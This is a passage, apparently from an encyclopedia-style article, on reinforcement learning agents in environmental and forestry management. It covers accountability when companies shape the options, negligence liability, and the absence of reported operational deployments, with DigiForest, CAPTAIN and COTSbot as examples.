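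Chapman and colleagues also worry about private companies supplying the software. A government may keep the final decision, but if a company has already defined the options, elected officials have lost some control. Publishing the reward, the list of actions and the simulator's known omissions would at least let other people challenge the company's choices.

If a fish stock collapses after managers follow an agent's advice, the managers, the developer or whoever chose the objective could be at fault. Chapman and colleagues note that a negligence claim would have to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is already difficult in ecosystems and may be harder when nobody can explain the agent's decision. Test records could help show foreseeability. For example, a developer whose tests showed heat entering the permafrost would find it difficult to claim that nobody could have expected thaw.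 But the risk of liability might discourage developers from testing unless the law or the buyer requires it.

### Use outside research

As of October 2026, no published study of forest and land-use agents reports an operational deployment. Companies or public agencies may be using such agents without publishing it. Chapman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning for environmental decisions was still mainly a proposal.

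*DigiForest* is the closest forestry example of advisory use. Its decision-support system combines tree measurements from robots with environmental data and management rules, and lets people compare plans for carbon, timber, resilience, protection and recreation. People, not a reinforcement learning agent, draw up the plans. CAPTAIN has produced maps that governments could use as advice, though none of its studies reports that a government has adopted one.

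No published study reports a reinforcement learning agent that controls planting, thinning or felling without human approval. Elsewhere in conservation, Chapman and colleagues describe COTSbot, an autonomous underwater robot on Australia's Great Barrier Reef that recognises crown-of-thorns starfish and gives them lethal injections. People chose its single task, and it does not decide how to manage the reef.
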